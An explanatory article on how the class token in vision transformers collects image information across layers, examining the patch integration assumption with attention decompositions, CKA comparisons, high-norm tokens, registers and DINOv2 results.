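# How the class token carries global information in vision transformers, and what this does to local features

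## What is the class token, and what is it assumed to do?

A vision transformer is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of small square patches, much as a language model processes text as a sequence of words. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google Research introduced it in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), and it has since become a standard basis for general-purpose image models. The network outputs one vector for each patch and one for the whole image. The patch vectors, called local features, are used for dense tasks, which need an answer at each location, such as outlining the objects in a street scene or estimating how far away each point is. The whole-image vector, called the image embedding, is used for classification and image search.

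In most vision transformers, the image embedding comes from the class token (written [CLS]), an extra vector that passes through the network alongside the patches. People usually think of its final state as a weighted average of the patch vectors, with the most weight on the important patches. The architecture allows this but doesn't enforce it, as the arithmetic inside a single layer shows.

### From pixels to tokens

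A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, cut into squares of 16 × 16, gives a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The network multiplies each patch's values by a learned matrix to get a vector of length $D$, called the patch token. $D$ stays the same throughout the network and is 768 in the "Base" size (it matches the number of colour values by coincidence), 1,024 in "Large" and 1,280 in "Huge".

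The network then adds a learned position embedding to each patch token, one for each place in the grid. Without these embeddings, the network would treat the patches as an unordered set. Removing them lowers accuracy less than one might expect. In a test with five labelled examples per class on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, Dosovitskiy and colleagues got 61.4% accuracy without position embeddings and 64.2% with them.

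The class token comes from BERT, an earlier language model. It is a learned vector added to the front of the sequence, which brings the length to 197 tokens, and it starts with the same value for every image. Any information it holds about a particular image must therefore come from the other tokens. The design does not fix which tokens supply this information or at what depth.

### One transformer block

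The 197 tokens pass through a stack of blocks: 12 in Base, 24 in Large, 32 in Huge. Write $z_{\ell-1}$ for all the tokens that enter block $\ell$. The block then computes

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}$$

$$z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

LN is LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of each token's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to every dimension. MSA is multi-head self-attention, which mixes tokens with one another. MLP is a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. The "+" terms are skip connections, which add the token's earlier state, unchanged, to what the layer has just computed. After the last block, one more LayerNorm turns the class token into the image embedding.

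Attention is therefore the only step that moves information between tokens. These equations also apply to the class token in the same way as to every other token. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* point out that most models process class and patch tokens with identical operations and weights, although the class token has to summarise the image and each patch token has to describe a small piece of it.

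### What attention computes for the class token

From each token's normalised state, three learned linear maps produce a query, a key and a value. For the class token, only its own query $q$ matters, together with the keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$ of all the tokens:

$$a = \mathrm{softmax}(q \cdot k_1, \ldots, q \cdot k_{N+1}), \qquad o = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights $a_i$ are positive and sum to one. (Dosovitskiy and colleagues also divide the scores by the square root of the query's length before the softmax, which here only changes how peaked the weights are.) There are $N+1$ terms for $N$ patches because the class token also attends to itself.

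Suppose there are three patches, the vectors have two entries, and the class token's query is (2, 1):

| Token | Key | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.61 | (4, 0) |
| Patch 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.22 | (0, 4) |
| Patch 3 | (1, −2) | 0 | 0.08 | (2, 2) |
| Class token | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0.08 | (1, 1) |

The weighted sum of the values is $o$ = (2.69, 1.15). An attention map shows the patch weights, here 0.61, 0.22 and 0.08, displayed at the patches' positions in the image. Real models run several of these computations, called heads, in parallel (12 in Base, each with queries of length 64), then join the results and multiply them by another matrix. A published attention map may show a single head or an average over heads.

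With the skip connection added and that last matrix left out, a class token that entered the layer as (0.5, 0.5) leaves attention as (3.19, 1.65), and most of that came from patch 1. If it entered as (30, −20), it leaves as (32.69, −18.85), almost unchanged. The attention map is the same in both cases. It shows how the class token divided its attention within this layer, but not how much the layer changed the token.

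### Which tokens the training loss acts on

What a token ends up holding depends on what the training loss demands of it. Marouani and colleagues sort the common methods by the token on which the loss acts:

| Method | What the loss compares | Token |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | Predicted and true label | Class |
| CLIP | An image and its caption | Class |
| DINO | Different crops of one image | Class |
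| Masked autoencoding (MAE) | Reconstructed and true pixels of hidden patches | Patch |
| iBOT, DINOv2 | Different crops, plus predicted features of hidden patches | Both |

DINO needs a longer explanation, since much of the evidence on class tokens comes from its successor DINOv2, a family of models from Meta. Training uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, and no labels. Each copy receives a different crop of the same image, and a small network on top (a head) converts the class token into a probability distribution over a large set of learned categories. The loss is

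$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DINO}} = -\sum p_t \log p_s$$

with $p_t$ from the teacher and $p_s$ from the student. It is low when the student's distribution for one crop matches the teacher's for another. Only the student learns by gradient descent. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's.

iBOT keeps this loss and adds one for patches. Some patches of the student's input give way to a learned mask token, while the teacher receives the whole crop. At each masked position the student's patch token has to predict the teacher's distribution for the patch that is missing, and the loss has the same form as before, summed over the masked positions. DINOv2 uses both losses. It also gives each its own head, where iBOT had shared one.

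The patch loss measurably affects local features. *DINOv2* (2023), the paper on the model family, reports that removing this loss lowered segmentation performance on ADE20K, a dataset of labelled scenes, from 47.1 to 44.2 mIoU (mean intersection over union, the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over classes). ImageNet accuracy fell only slightly, from 85.8% to 85.3%.

Supervised training, CLIP and DINO apply no loss to the patch tokens, so these tokens are trained only through their effect on the class token. In the last block, the class token attends to the patch states that enter the block, so the loss does not depend on the patch vectors that the block outputs. People use these output vectors as local features. It is a little surprising that they work at all, yet Marouani and colleagues describe DINO's as excellent. Skip connections presumably help, because they carry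 forward the patch states that the class token used.

A model can also do without a class token and use average pooling, which feeds the mean of the final patch tokens to the classifier. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' first attempt at this did very badly, but they traced the whole gap to the learning rate. With a suitable rate for each, the two designs worked about equally well. They kept the class token to stay close to the original transformer for text, so it is more a convention than a necessity. Under average pooling, the image embedding trivially comes from the final patch tokens, because each of the $N$ patches contributes exactly $1/N$ of it.

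### The patch integration assumption

With a class token the answer is no longer trivial, but many people have treated it as if it were. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, call this habit the patch integration assumption: the view that the image embedding is an attention-weighted average of the final patch features. (Strictly, the average is over the values of the patch tokens that enter the last layer.)

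It is attractive to assume that the class token is a weighted average of the patch vectors, because an attention map would then show what the model used. A weight of 0.61 on one patch would mean that 61% of the average came from that patch, and anyone could check whether the model classified a photograph by the dog or by the sofa behind it. The assumption also suggests that patch vectors and image embeddings lie in the same space, since averaging vectors gives a vector of the same kind. One could then search an image for the patches that best match a global description. The assumption is also easy to apply, because the model already computes the attention weights and no extra module has to be trained.

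Attention maps can carry usable location information. In *Know Your Attention Maps*, Hanna and Borth (2025) trained a Base-size model with one class token for each object class, using only image-level labels such as "dog" or "train". They then thresholded each class token's attention map to outline the object. On the Pascal VOC 2012 validation images, these outlines reached 73.7 mIoU, slightly ahead of the best earlier single-stage method at 73.5. To get this result, they masked class tokens at random during training to tie each one to its class, and pruned about two thirds of the attention heads to reduce noise. The result is good evidence that attention can locate objects in a model built for the purpose, but weaker evidence that the attention map of an off-the-shelf model accounts for that model's image embedding.

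The attention formula itself shows what the assumption leaves out. After attention in the last block, the class token is (again omitting the final matrix)

$$\sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i \; + \; a_{\text{cls}} v_{\text{cls}} \; + \; z_{\text{cls}}^{\text{prev}}$$

The first term is the patch average, the second is the class token's attention to itself, and the third is its previous state, carried over by the skip connection. The assumption amounts to claiming that the first term dominates. That may vary between trained models, so it has to be measured. Lappe and Giese measured it and found that the result depends on model size. They use "decoupling" to mean a mismatch between the image embedding and what the last layer draws from the patches. Even where the first term dominates, a patch with a large attention weight contributes little if its value vector is very short.

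Some models also produce high-norm tokens, which are patch tokens with abnormally long vectors, often in regions with little detail, such as a plain background. Darcet and colleagues, who described these tokens, concluded that the network uses them to store information about the whole image, at the expense of local content. They proposed adding register tokens, extra learned tokens that, like the class token, stand for no patch, to give the network somewhere else to store this information. As *DINO-QPM* (2026) explains, users normally discard the registers at the output and keep the class and patch tokens. Lappe and Giese state that only the larger vision transformers had shown high-norm tokens, but *Registers in Small Vision Transformers* (Bach et al., 2025) also found them in DeiT-III Small, a small supervised model. The class token can also attend to registers, which adds another term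 to the sum above.

### Two meanings of "consistent"

Papers on this subject often examine whether local and global features are consistent. "Consistent" can mean agreement, where the image embedding matches what the patches supply to it, or locality, where each patch token still describes its own place in the image.

A model could have either locality or agreement without the other. If a network copied the image embedding into every patch token, any weighted average of the patches would equal the embedding, so agreement would be perfect, but the patch tokens would be useless for telling a window from a wall. A model would have locality without agreement if every patch token described its own location faithfully, but the class token's summary was complete ten layers before the end and took almost nothing from the final patches.

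Real models drift in the first of these directions. *DINOv3* (2025), the paper on Meta's successor to DINOv2, tracks two large models over long training runs, one the size of DINOv2's giant model and the other with about 7 billion parameters. Classification from the class token kept improving throughout. Segmentation from the patch tokens peaked at around 200,000 steps and then declined, in the larger model to below its early level. Meanwhile, the cosine similarity between the class token and the patch tokens (the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, 1 when they point the same way) rose. The patch tokens were becoming more like the global summary and worse at representing their own locations. High-norm tokens don't explain the decline, because these models had registers and their patch norms stayed stable. This is a correlation over training, so it doesn't show that the rising similarity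 caused the decline, but it does show that high class-to-patch similarity can't be taken as a sign of good local features.

The locality of patch tokens involves at least two separate properties, appearance and correspondence. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both in pairs of models at four sizes, with one model in each pair trained with DINO's loss alone and the other with iBOT's patch loss added. They measured appearance by how well a linear model can recover a patch's colours, edges and textures from its token. To measure correspondence, they cropped a region out of an image, enlarged it, ran it through the network, and checked whether the closest matches to its patch tokens were inside the right region of the full image.

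In the two smaller sizes, the patch loss made correspondence substantially worse and left appearance about the same. In the two larger sizes, correspondence stayed about the same or improved, but all six of their appearance measures fell at the last block. A patch token can therefore still describe its location for a task that depends on what the patch looks like but not for one that depends on where its match is, or the reverse, even within the same model.

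### Linear probes, CKA and the DINOv2 sizes

One of two measuring tools that recur in this literature is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained on features from a frozen network. The segmentation curves in *DINOv3* come from a probe on the patch tokens, and the classification curves from a probe on the class token. Weng and colleagues use a regression version to predict colours and textures. A successful probe shows that a linear map can extract the information from the features, but not that the network uses it. If a probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that is harder to extract.

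The other tool, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares two sets of features for the same images. Put one set in a matrix $X$ with a row for each image, the other in $Y$, and subtract the mean from every column. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)\,\mathrm{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)}}$$

The matrix $XX^\top$ contains the similarity between every pair of images, and CKA measures how similar two such matrices are, from 0 to 1, ignoring their overall scale. For example, suppose four photographs show a dog indoors, a dog outdoors, a cat indoors and a cat outdoors, and the first set of features is a single number, +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. If the second set is +1 for indoors and −1 for outdoors, CKA is 0, because the two sets group the images in unrelated ways. If the second set is −5 for dogs and +5 for cats, CKA is 1.

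In the last case, every feature in the second set has the opposite sign from its counterpart and five times the size, but neither difference affects CKA. CKA compares how two representations arrange a set of images, regardless of rotation, reflection and overall scale. This makes it the right tool for testing whether the patches' contribution arranges images the same way the image embedding does. But a CKA near 1 doesn't justify comparing a patch vector with an image embedding by the angle between them, or show that the patch contribution is large.

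Lappe and Giese apply CKA to four sizes of DINOv2: small (21 million parameters), base (86 million), large (300 million) and giant (1.1 billion). These models differ in training as well as size. According to *DINOv2*, Meta trained the giant model from scratch and distilled the smaller ones from it, training them to reproduce its outputs. Distillation used the same two losses but removed the masking, so the smaller models never had to predict a hidden patch. A distilled large model still beat one trained from scratch on all 12 benchmarks in the paper's comparison. When the giant model behaves differently from the other three, its size or its training could explain the difference.

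## How does image information get into the class token?

Each block has a skip connection that carries the class token's existing state forward, so the image embedding may include information that patches contributed at any block. The last attention map covers only the final block.

### The class token as a running sum

Call the attention and MLP updates that block $\ell$ adds to the class token $u_\ell$ and $m_\ell$. After $L$ blocks the class token is

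$$z_{\text{cls}}^{(L)} = z_{\text{cls}}^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} u_\ell + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} m_\ell$$

The first term, the learned starting vector with its position embedding, is the same for every image, and the MLP works on each token separately. Everything the class token holds about a particular image therefore came in through the attention updates.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this expansion to take CLIP's image embedding apart. They split each attention update further, by head and by token:

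$$u_\ell = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{i=0}^{N} a_i^{\ell,h}\, W^{\ell,h} z_i^{(\ell-1)}$$

Here $a_i^{\ell,h}$ is the attention weight from the class token to token $i$ in head $h$ of block $\ell$, with $i = 0$ for the class token itself. The matrix $W^{\ell,h}$ combines the head's value map with its share of the output matrix. (The formula leaves out the LayerNorm before attention. The final LayerNorm does no harm to the sum: for any one image its mean and standard deviation are fixed numbers, so it treats all the terms alike.)

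A Base model has 12 blocks, 12 heads and 196 patches, which makes 28,224 patch terms. The last block's attention maps cover 2,352 of them.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a model has four blocks and computes a "dog" score from the final class token. The starting vector contributes 0.1 to the score, the four attention updates contribute 0.2, 0.7, 2.5 and 0.5 in order, and the MLPs contribute nothing. The total is 4.0, but the last attention map concerns only the 0.5 from the fourth block. If the third block attended to the dog's head and the fourth mostly to the sofa, the last map would highlight the sofa even though most of the score came from the dog's head.

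The formula uses each patch token's state at the depth where the class token attends to it. In the first block, this state is little more than the patch's own colours and position. In later blocks it also contains information from other patches, so a term labelled "patch 57, block 11" may carry information from all over the image. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) make this point in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* about their version of the sum, which they extended to several other kinds of vision transformer. Even the attention maps from every block and head would therefore not be enough to trace the image embedding back to pixels.

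### How large the updates are at each depth

In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared the size of the updates with the size of the state they join. For each token and each layer they computed

$$\frac{\lVert z \rVert}{\lVert f(z) \rVert}$$

where $z$ is the state on the skip connection and $f(z)$ is the update from attention or the MLP. A token of length 20 that receives an update of length 5 has a ratio of 4. A high ratio means that the token passes through the layer nearly unchanged.

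In a Base model trained on ImageNet, the class token had high ratios in the first half of the network and low ones in the second half, while patch tokens showed the reverse. So the first half mainly transforms the patch tokens and leaves the class token almost unchanged, and the second half mainly transforms the class token. The cosine similarity between each layer's output and the state on the skip connection showed the same pattern. In a second Base model, with patches of 32 × 32 pixels, most of the change to the class token in the later layers came from the MLPs.

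These ratios measure length, not importance. A short update early on can still change what the class token attends to later. Raghu and colleagues tested the skip connections directly by training models with them removed from a single block. When that block was in the middle of the network, performance dropped by 4%, and the layers before it had little CKA similarity to the layers after it.

The handover halfway through the network is also not universal. Lappe and Giese found that the class token still changes sharply at the last layer in the three smaller DINOv2 models. In the giant model, however, the token is nearly final before that layer, and the skip connection dominates the output.

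### Which updates affect the answer

A more direct test of whether an update matters is to remove it from the sum and measure how the model's accuracy changes. Gandelsman and colleagues did this with three sizes of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. They replaced terms with their averages over the ImageNet validation images, which removes the differences between images but keeps the typical value. Then they measured zero-shot accuracy, where the model picks the class whose written name has the embedding closest to the image's.

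Replacing all the MLP terms together lowered accuracy by only 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing the attention terms of all but the last four layers also made little difference, but replacing those of the last four as well reduced accuracy drastically. In these models, then, attention updates from about four layers matter directly, and the last layer's attention map covers only one of those layers.

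The small effect of the MLPs seems to conflict with Raghu and colleagues' finding that MLPs make most of the late change to the class token. Both results could hold because much of the MLP update may be the same for every image, and replacing such an update with its average changes almost nothing, even if the update is very large. The models also differ in training, so this is only a possible explanation.

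The test measures only direct effects. It removes an early layer's own term from the final sum but keeps everything that later layers computed with that term present. If block 5 added weak evidence of an animal to the class token, and this changed where the token attended in block 22, the result counts towards block 22. The early layers may therefore matter much more than the test suggests.

Balasubramanian and colleagues removed layers from the other end, starting with the last. The accuracy of CLIP and DINOv2 soon fell to zero. Two models trained on ImageNet, the supervised DeiT and the original DINO, declined gradually and reached zero only after more than half of the layers were gone. The researchers suggest that models trained on ImageNet encode the features useful for its classes redundantly, in several layers. Labels can't be the reason for this redundancy, since DINO doesn't use any.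 In such a model, the last attention map shows one of several overlapping contributions, and the model could have reached the same answer with a different one.

### Class information appears in the patches first

Linear probes can show when the class token gains information about the image's class. In *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict ImageNet classes at every layer of CLIP ViT-L/14, the Large size with 14 × 14-pixel patches. They compared probes on the class token with probes on the average of the patch tokens, excluding high-norm ones. The class token probes were less accurate at middle depth and overtook the patch-average probes only in the final layers.

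This fits the late attention updates in OpenCLIP well. Interactions among the patch tokens extract much of the image's content, and the class token collects it in the late layers.

In a supervised Base model, Raghu and colleagues found the same pattern in the last layers but a different one in the middle layers. The class token and the average of the tokens performed about equally well until the last several layers, where the average stopped improving and the class token kept improving. They used only ten labelled images per class for their probes, and the model's size and training were also different, so any of these differences could explain the discrepancy.

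Patch tokens don't need the class token to develop class information. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (2023) applied the model's own classifier to patch tokens in the last block, and it identified the correct class for 60.73% of them on average. Switching off attention between patches reduced this figure to 0.12%, while switching off attention from the patches to the class token didn't change it.

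An experiment in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) cut the class token off from the patches until the last attention block, while the patches could still exchange information with one another. The model still classified 78.61% of the ImageNet validation images correctly. The paper concludes that the class token captures global information mostly at the last layer.

That conclusion is stronger than the experiment allows. The experiment shows that a single round of attention at the end can be enough, but an intact model might still collect its information over many layers. A class token with no access to the patches has the same state for every image, so it enters the last block with the same query every time. Since that fixed query was enough to extract the class from most images, nearly all the processing that made the class extractable must have happened in the patch tokens.

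The class token's query can be unlike the patch tokens' queries even though the same weights compute both. Marouani and colleagues found that the LayerNorm before attention brings the similarity between class and patch tokens close to zero.

A separate summary token may also help the patch tokens stay local. Raghu and colleagues trained one model with a class token and another with average pooling, and used CKA to compare patch tokens in the final block with patches of the input image. In the class-token model, patch tokens from the interior of the image were most similar to the input at their own location. This match was much weaker in the average-pooling model, where a single patch token classified the image about as well as the average of all of them. Average pooling plausibly has this effect because it trains every patch token as an equal part of the global answer. The class-token model's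 patch tokens did poorly when probed one at a time, which seems to conflict with the 60.73% above. The models and tests differ, and how much global information a single patch token holds probably depends on both.

### Removing high-norm tokens in the last layers

If the class token collects its information late, whatever draws its attention away in the late layers should make the image embedding worse. In CLIP ViT-L/14, a typical image has two or three high-norm tokens, which receive a large share of the attention from all the other tokens. Lu and colleagues call these tokens attention sinks and found that their value vectors are much smaller than average once the tokens have formed. Attention to a sink therefore adds little to the class token. If sinks took 60% of the attention weight and their values were close to zero, the ordinary patches would supply only 40% of a normal weighted average.

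When Lu and colleagues masked the strongest sink, another patch token became a sink in its place, and when they masked that one, a third did. They repeated this until no new sinks appeared, counting a token as a sink if the class token attended to it more than to itself at a chosen layer. Then, without retraining the model, they replaced all these sinks in the final layers with nearby ordinary patch tokens.

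The effect was tested on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions. Flickr30k is a similar collection. The measure, R@1, is the percentage of queries for which the model's first result is correct.

| Task | Unmodified CLIP | Sinks replaced late |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, find the image for a caption | 35.33 | 37.47 |
| COCO, find a caption for the image | 56.06 | 57.74 |
| Flickr30k, find the image for a caption | 65.20 | 66.96 |
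| Flickr30k, find a caption for the image | 85.10 | 87.40 |
| ImageNet, zero-shot accuracy | 75.96 | 76.26 |

The gains are consistent but small, so the class token was evidently already receiving most of the useful information. Lu and colleagues attribute the gains to the replacement freeing attention for informative patches. This is plausible, but the replacement also changes what the other patch tokens receive in those layers, and the scores don't separate the two effects.

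The effect of masking the sinks depends strongly on depth. Masking them before they formed did not affect retrieval, because other tokens took over. Masking them soon after they formed, together with their potential replacements, made retrieval considerably worse. So the network needs these tokens in the middle layers but would do slightly better without them in the final layers.

In DINOv2's large model, the same late replacement left ImageNet accuracy unchanged at 78.62% and raised segmentation on Pascal VOC 2012 from 77.54 to 79.65 mIoU. The sinks in that model seem to have harmed the local features but hardly the image embedding.

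### Class tokens that no loss acts on

The class token learns to collect the right information only if the training objective encourages this. Masked autoencoding (MAE) doesn't, because its loss covers only the reconstructed patches. MAE models have a class token, and people use it as an image embedding, but during training it affects the loss only through the patch tokens that attend to it.

In *Beyond [cls]*, Przewięźlikowski, Balestriero and colleagues (2024) compared the attention of MAE's class token with that of the class token in models whose loss acts on it, including DINO and iBOT. They ran the 50,000 ImageNet validation images through each model and took two measurements in every block.

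One was the share of attention that the class token gives to itself. In MAE it is large, around 40–50%. In the other models it falls with depth, so that more of the attention goes to the patches. The second measurement was how evenly the class token spreads the rest of its attention. They rescaled the patch weights to sum to one and computed the entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} a'_i \log a'_i$$

which is 0 if all the weight falls on one patch and 5.28 if all 196 patches get the same. MAE's average over all blocks was 5.03, and DINO's was 4.70. Translated into patches, 5.03 is what an even spread over about 153 of them would give, and 4.70 corresponds to about 110. The averages understate the contrast at the end of the network, since the entropy in DINO and similar models falls in the deeper blocks and MAE's stays high throughout. MAE's class token therefore does something close to average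 pooling, and its attention map has little to show.

The information is there in the patches, however. Przewięźlikowski and colleagues trained a linear function that gives each final patch token a score, turned the scores into weights with a softmax, and used the weighted sum as the image embedding. For a Base model this adds 769 parameters to the linear classifier, and the network itself stays frozen. ImageNet accuracy was as follows:

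| Model | Class token | Patch average | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE Small | 47.4 | 47.1 | 54.4 |
| MAE Base | 67.8 | 65.8 | 71.6 |
| MAE Large | 75.8 | 73.0 | 77.4 |
| MAE Huge | 77.0 | 73.8 | 78.1 |
| DINO Base | 76.6 | 71.1 | 75.2 |
| DINOv2 Base | 83.2 | 81.9 | 83.5 |

The labels used to train the learned weights do not seem to explain the gain, even though the class token was trained without them. DINO did slightly worse with learned weights that were also trained on labels, because its class token was already selecting patches about as well as those weights could. MAE's deficit also shrinks as the model grows, from 7 points in Small to about 1 in Huge.

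Further tests on MAE Base support the view that the problem is which patches get the most weight. Weighting the final patch tokens by MAE's own average attention map gave 67.8%, the same as the class token. Weighting them by the attention map from DINO, a different network, gave 70.9%. Concentrated attention alone didn't help. The MAE head with the lowest attention entropy gave 66.3%, because the region it concentrated on often wasn't the object.

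The heavy attention of MAE's class token to itself is a less reliable warning sign. When Przewięźlikowski and colleagues fine-tuned MAE for classification with a loss on the class token, accuracy rose to 80.0% and the token's attention to the patches became about as selective as in the other models. The token's attention to itself also increased. They suspect that the weight removed from irrelevant patches shifted to the class token itself, since attention weights always sum to one.

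## Does the final image embedding come from the final patch features?

In the two smaller DINOv2 models, the final image embedding comes largely from the final patch features. In the giant model it doesn't, because the class token is almost finished before the last layer, and what it collects from the patches there is a poor match for the finished embedding. Results for the large model are mixed. Lappe and Giese found this by measuring what goes into the class token in the last layer of the models as Meta released them.

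### Three terms in the last layer

The original DINOv2 models are the simplest case because they have no registers. After attention in the last block, their class token is the sum of the patch term $p$ (the attention-weighted patch average), a term from the class token's attention to itself, and the skip term (its previous state). Lappe and Giese call everything except the patch term the non-patch contribution.

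The balance between the patch term and the skip term depends on training, because longer value vectors make the attention update larger relative to the state it is added to.

### How much the last layer changes the class token

The skip connection has no attention weight, so Lappe and Giese used the norms of the patch term and the skip term as a proxy for how much each contributed. They computed these norms for each model on the COCO validation images. Both terms contributed in the small, base and large models, but the skip term strongly dominated in the giant model.

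Lappe and Giese also measured the cosine similarity between the class token's state after each layer and its final state. In the three smaller models, the similarity stayed low up to the second-to-last layer and then jumped. In the giant model, it rose gradually, and the state before the last layer was already very close to the final one. They conclude that the last layer of the smaller models determines the output by integrating patch features, whereas the last layer of the giant model only makes small corrections.

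The conclusion about the smaller models needs some care, because the last layer also contains an MLP, which changes the class token without access to the patches. A jump at the last layer may therefore come from the MLP rather than from attention to the patches. In one of the Base models that Raghu and colleagues studied, the MLPs accounted for most of the late change.

The smooth curve of the giant model has a different weakness, because a few very large entries can dominate a cosine. If two vectors share one entry of 200, and their other thousand entries are unrelated numbers around 1 in size, their cosine is still about 0.98. Lappe and Giese found entries like this in the giant model's register tokens and warn against trusting cosines there, but they don't report the same check for the class token. A few large entries can also make the skip term long, so the norm measurement has the same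 problem.

### Why the length of a term is not enough

Take an invented case with vectors of two entries. The skip term is (4, 0) and the patch term is (0, 1), so the output is (4, 1). The cosine between the patch term and the output is

$$\frac{(0,1)\cdot(4,1)}{1 \times \sqrt{17}} = 0.24$$

If the patch term is (1, 0) instead, the output becomes (5, 0) and the cosine is 1. The skip term is four times as long as the patch term in both cases, but the patch term points away from the output in the first and exactly along it in the second. Norms alone therefore can't show whether the patches point away from the image embedding.

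A cosine for a single image doesn't answer the question either, because an image embedding is useful for how it places images relative to one another. The three cases below therefore use a set of images, the four photographs from the CKA example: a dog indoors, a dog outdoors, a cat indoors and a cat outdoors. In each case, the skip term has length 4 and the patch term has length 1.

| Case | Skip term | Patch term | Cosine, patch term and output | CKA, patch term and output |
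|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) for dogs, (−4, 0) for cats | (1, 0) for dogs, (−1, 0) for cats | 1 | 1 |
| B | (4, 0) for dogs, (−4, 0) for cats | (0, 1) indoors, (0, −1) outdoors | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| C | (4, 0) for every photograph | (0, 1) for dogs, (0, −1) for cats | 0.24 | 1 |

Case B is real decoupling. The output mostly separates dogs from cats, while the last layer's patch term separates indoor from outdoor scenes.

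Case C has the same norms and the same cosine but leads to the opposite conclusion. The long skip term is identical for all four photographs, so it carries no information about any of them. Everything that distinguishes a dog from a cat in the output comes from the short patch term. CKA detects this because it first subtracts each column's mean, which removes whatever all the images share.

In Case A, the patch term arranges the photographs exactly as the output does, but so does the skip term, and the output would separate dogs from cats just as well without the patches. A high CKA therefore shows that the patches and the embedding arrange images similarly, but not that the embedding depends on the patches.

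### Patch-only and skip-only outputs

Lappe and Giese recomputed the class token's output from the patch features alone and from the skip connection alone, then used CKA to compare each version with the unaltered output. They found no evidence of a disconnect in the small and base models. In the giant model, the patch-only output arranged the images differently from the full output. The results on COCO and ImageNet agreed.

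This rules out case C for the giant model. The skip term is long, but it isn't just a constant that hides an informative patch term. It also rules out case A, where a short patch term repeats what the skip term already contains. The giant model's last layer takes little from the patches, and what it does take differs from the embedding.

High-norm tokens make this result stronger. In a model without registers, the patch term includes these tokens and the global information in them, so a high CKA for the patch-only output would not have proved that the class token was gathering local content. In the giant model, the patch term did not match the output even with any such tokens included.

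The large model is harder to classify. It has a substantial patch term and a jump at the last layer, and Lappe and Giese count both as signs that it follows the patch integration assumption. But when they describe the CKA results, they write that patch features fail to represent the output faithfully in "the larger models", in the plural. In their concluding discussion, they name only the giant model as decoupled.

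The patch term can be substantial and still have a low CKA with the output. If the patch term in case B were twice as long, which would make it half the length of the skip term, its CKA would still be only 0.24. If the two terms were equally long, it would be 0.71. The large model's last layer may likewise take a good deal from the patches while the skip connection determines much of how the images are arranged.

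### Patches against registers

In the other half of the study, Lappe and Giese used the DINOv2 models that Meta trained with registers to test whether the attention output comes from the patches or from the registers. In these models, the attention output has a register term $r$ as well as a patch term. They left the skip connection out of this comparison because it is added after attention and doesn't affect what attention extracts.

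Lappe and Giese first measured how the class token divides its attention in the last layer. For each COCO validation image, they averaged the attention weights over heads, then added up the weights on patches and on registers, so that the two shares sum to one. In the smaller models, the class token attended mainly to the patches, while in the large and giant models it gave a larger share to the registers. In the giant model, the patches' share also varied widely between images, from most of the attention to almost none. Lappe and Giese leave open what causes this variation.

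Attention shares can be misleading because the registers might be attention sinks, like those Lu and colleagues studied, or might just repeat information the patches provide. So Lappe and Giese set the last layer's attention to either the registers or the patches to zero, computed the output from the other, and compared it with the full output.

In the small and base models, the patch-only output matched the full output almost perfectly by CKA. The match got worse as the models grew, and in the giant model the register-only output matched the full output better than the patch-only output did. The giant model's registers therefore not only collect attention but also largely determine which images get similar outputs from the last attention step, so their content must differ from image to image.

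Zeroing attention in the last attention step is a mild intervention because it only separates a sum into its parts. Doing so in the middle of the network would give every later layer an input unlike anything seen in training.

Part of the fall in CKA may still come from the varying attention split. Suppose the class token gives 90% of its attention to the patches for one photograph and 10% for another. With the registers zeroed, the first photograph's patch term will tend to be much longer than the second's, even if both point in the right direction. CKA is unaffected by a scale factor that all images share, but it is affected by one that varies between images. The patches do contribute less to the second photograph, but that doesn't mean they contain different information. Rescaling every patch term to the same length before computing CKA would separate the effect of length from that of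 information.

Leaving out the skip connection limits the register result more seriously. In the giant model without registers, attention makes only small corrections to a nearly final class token. If the giant model with registers works the same way, the registers supply most of a small correction, and most of the image embedding comes from the skip connection. Lappe and Giese don't measure the two effects together in one model, and they leave the relation between them as a question for later work.

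### Classification from patch features alone

CKA is an abstract score, so Lappe and Giese added a classification test. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they randomly drew one training image and one test image. They trained a classifier on the full output for the training images, then tested it on outputs computed from only the patches or only the registers. An answer counted as correct if the true class was among the classifier's top five guesses, which would happen 0.5% of the time with random guessing.

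The classifier did poorly with patch-only outputs for the large and giant models. Lappe and Giese take this to show that the class token doesn't get class-relevant information from the patch features in these models.

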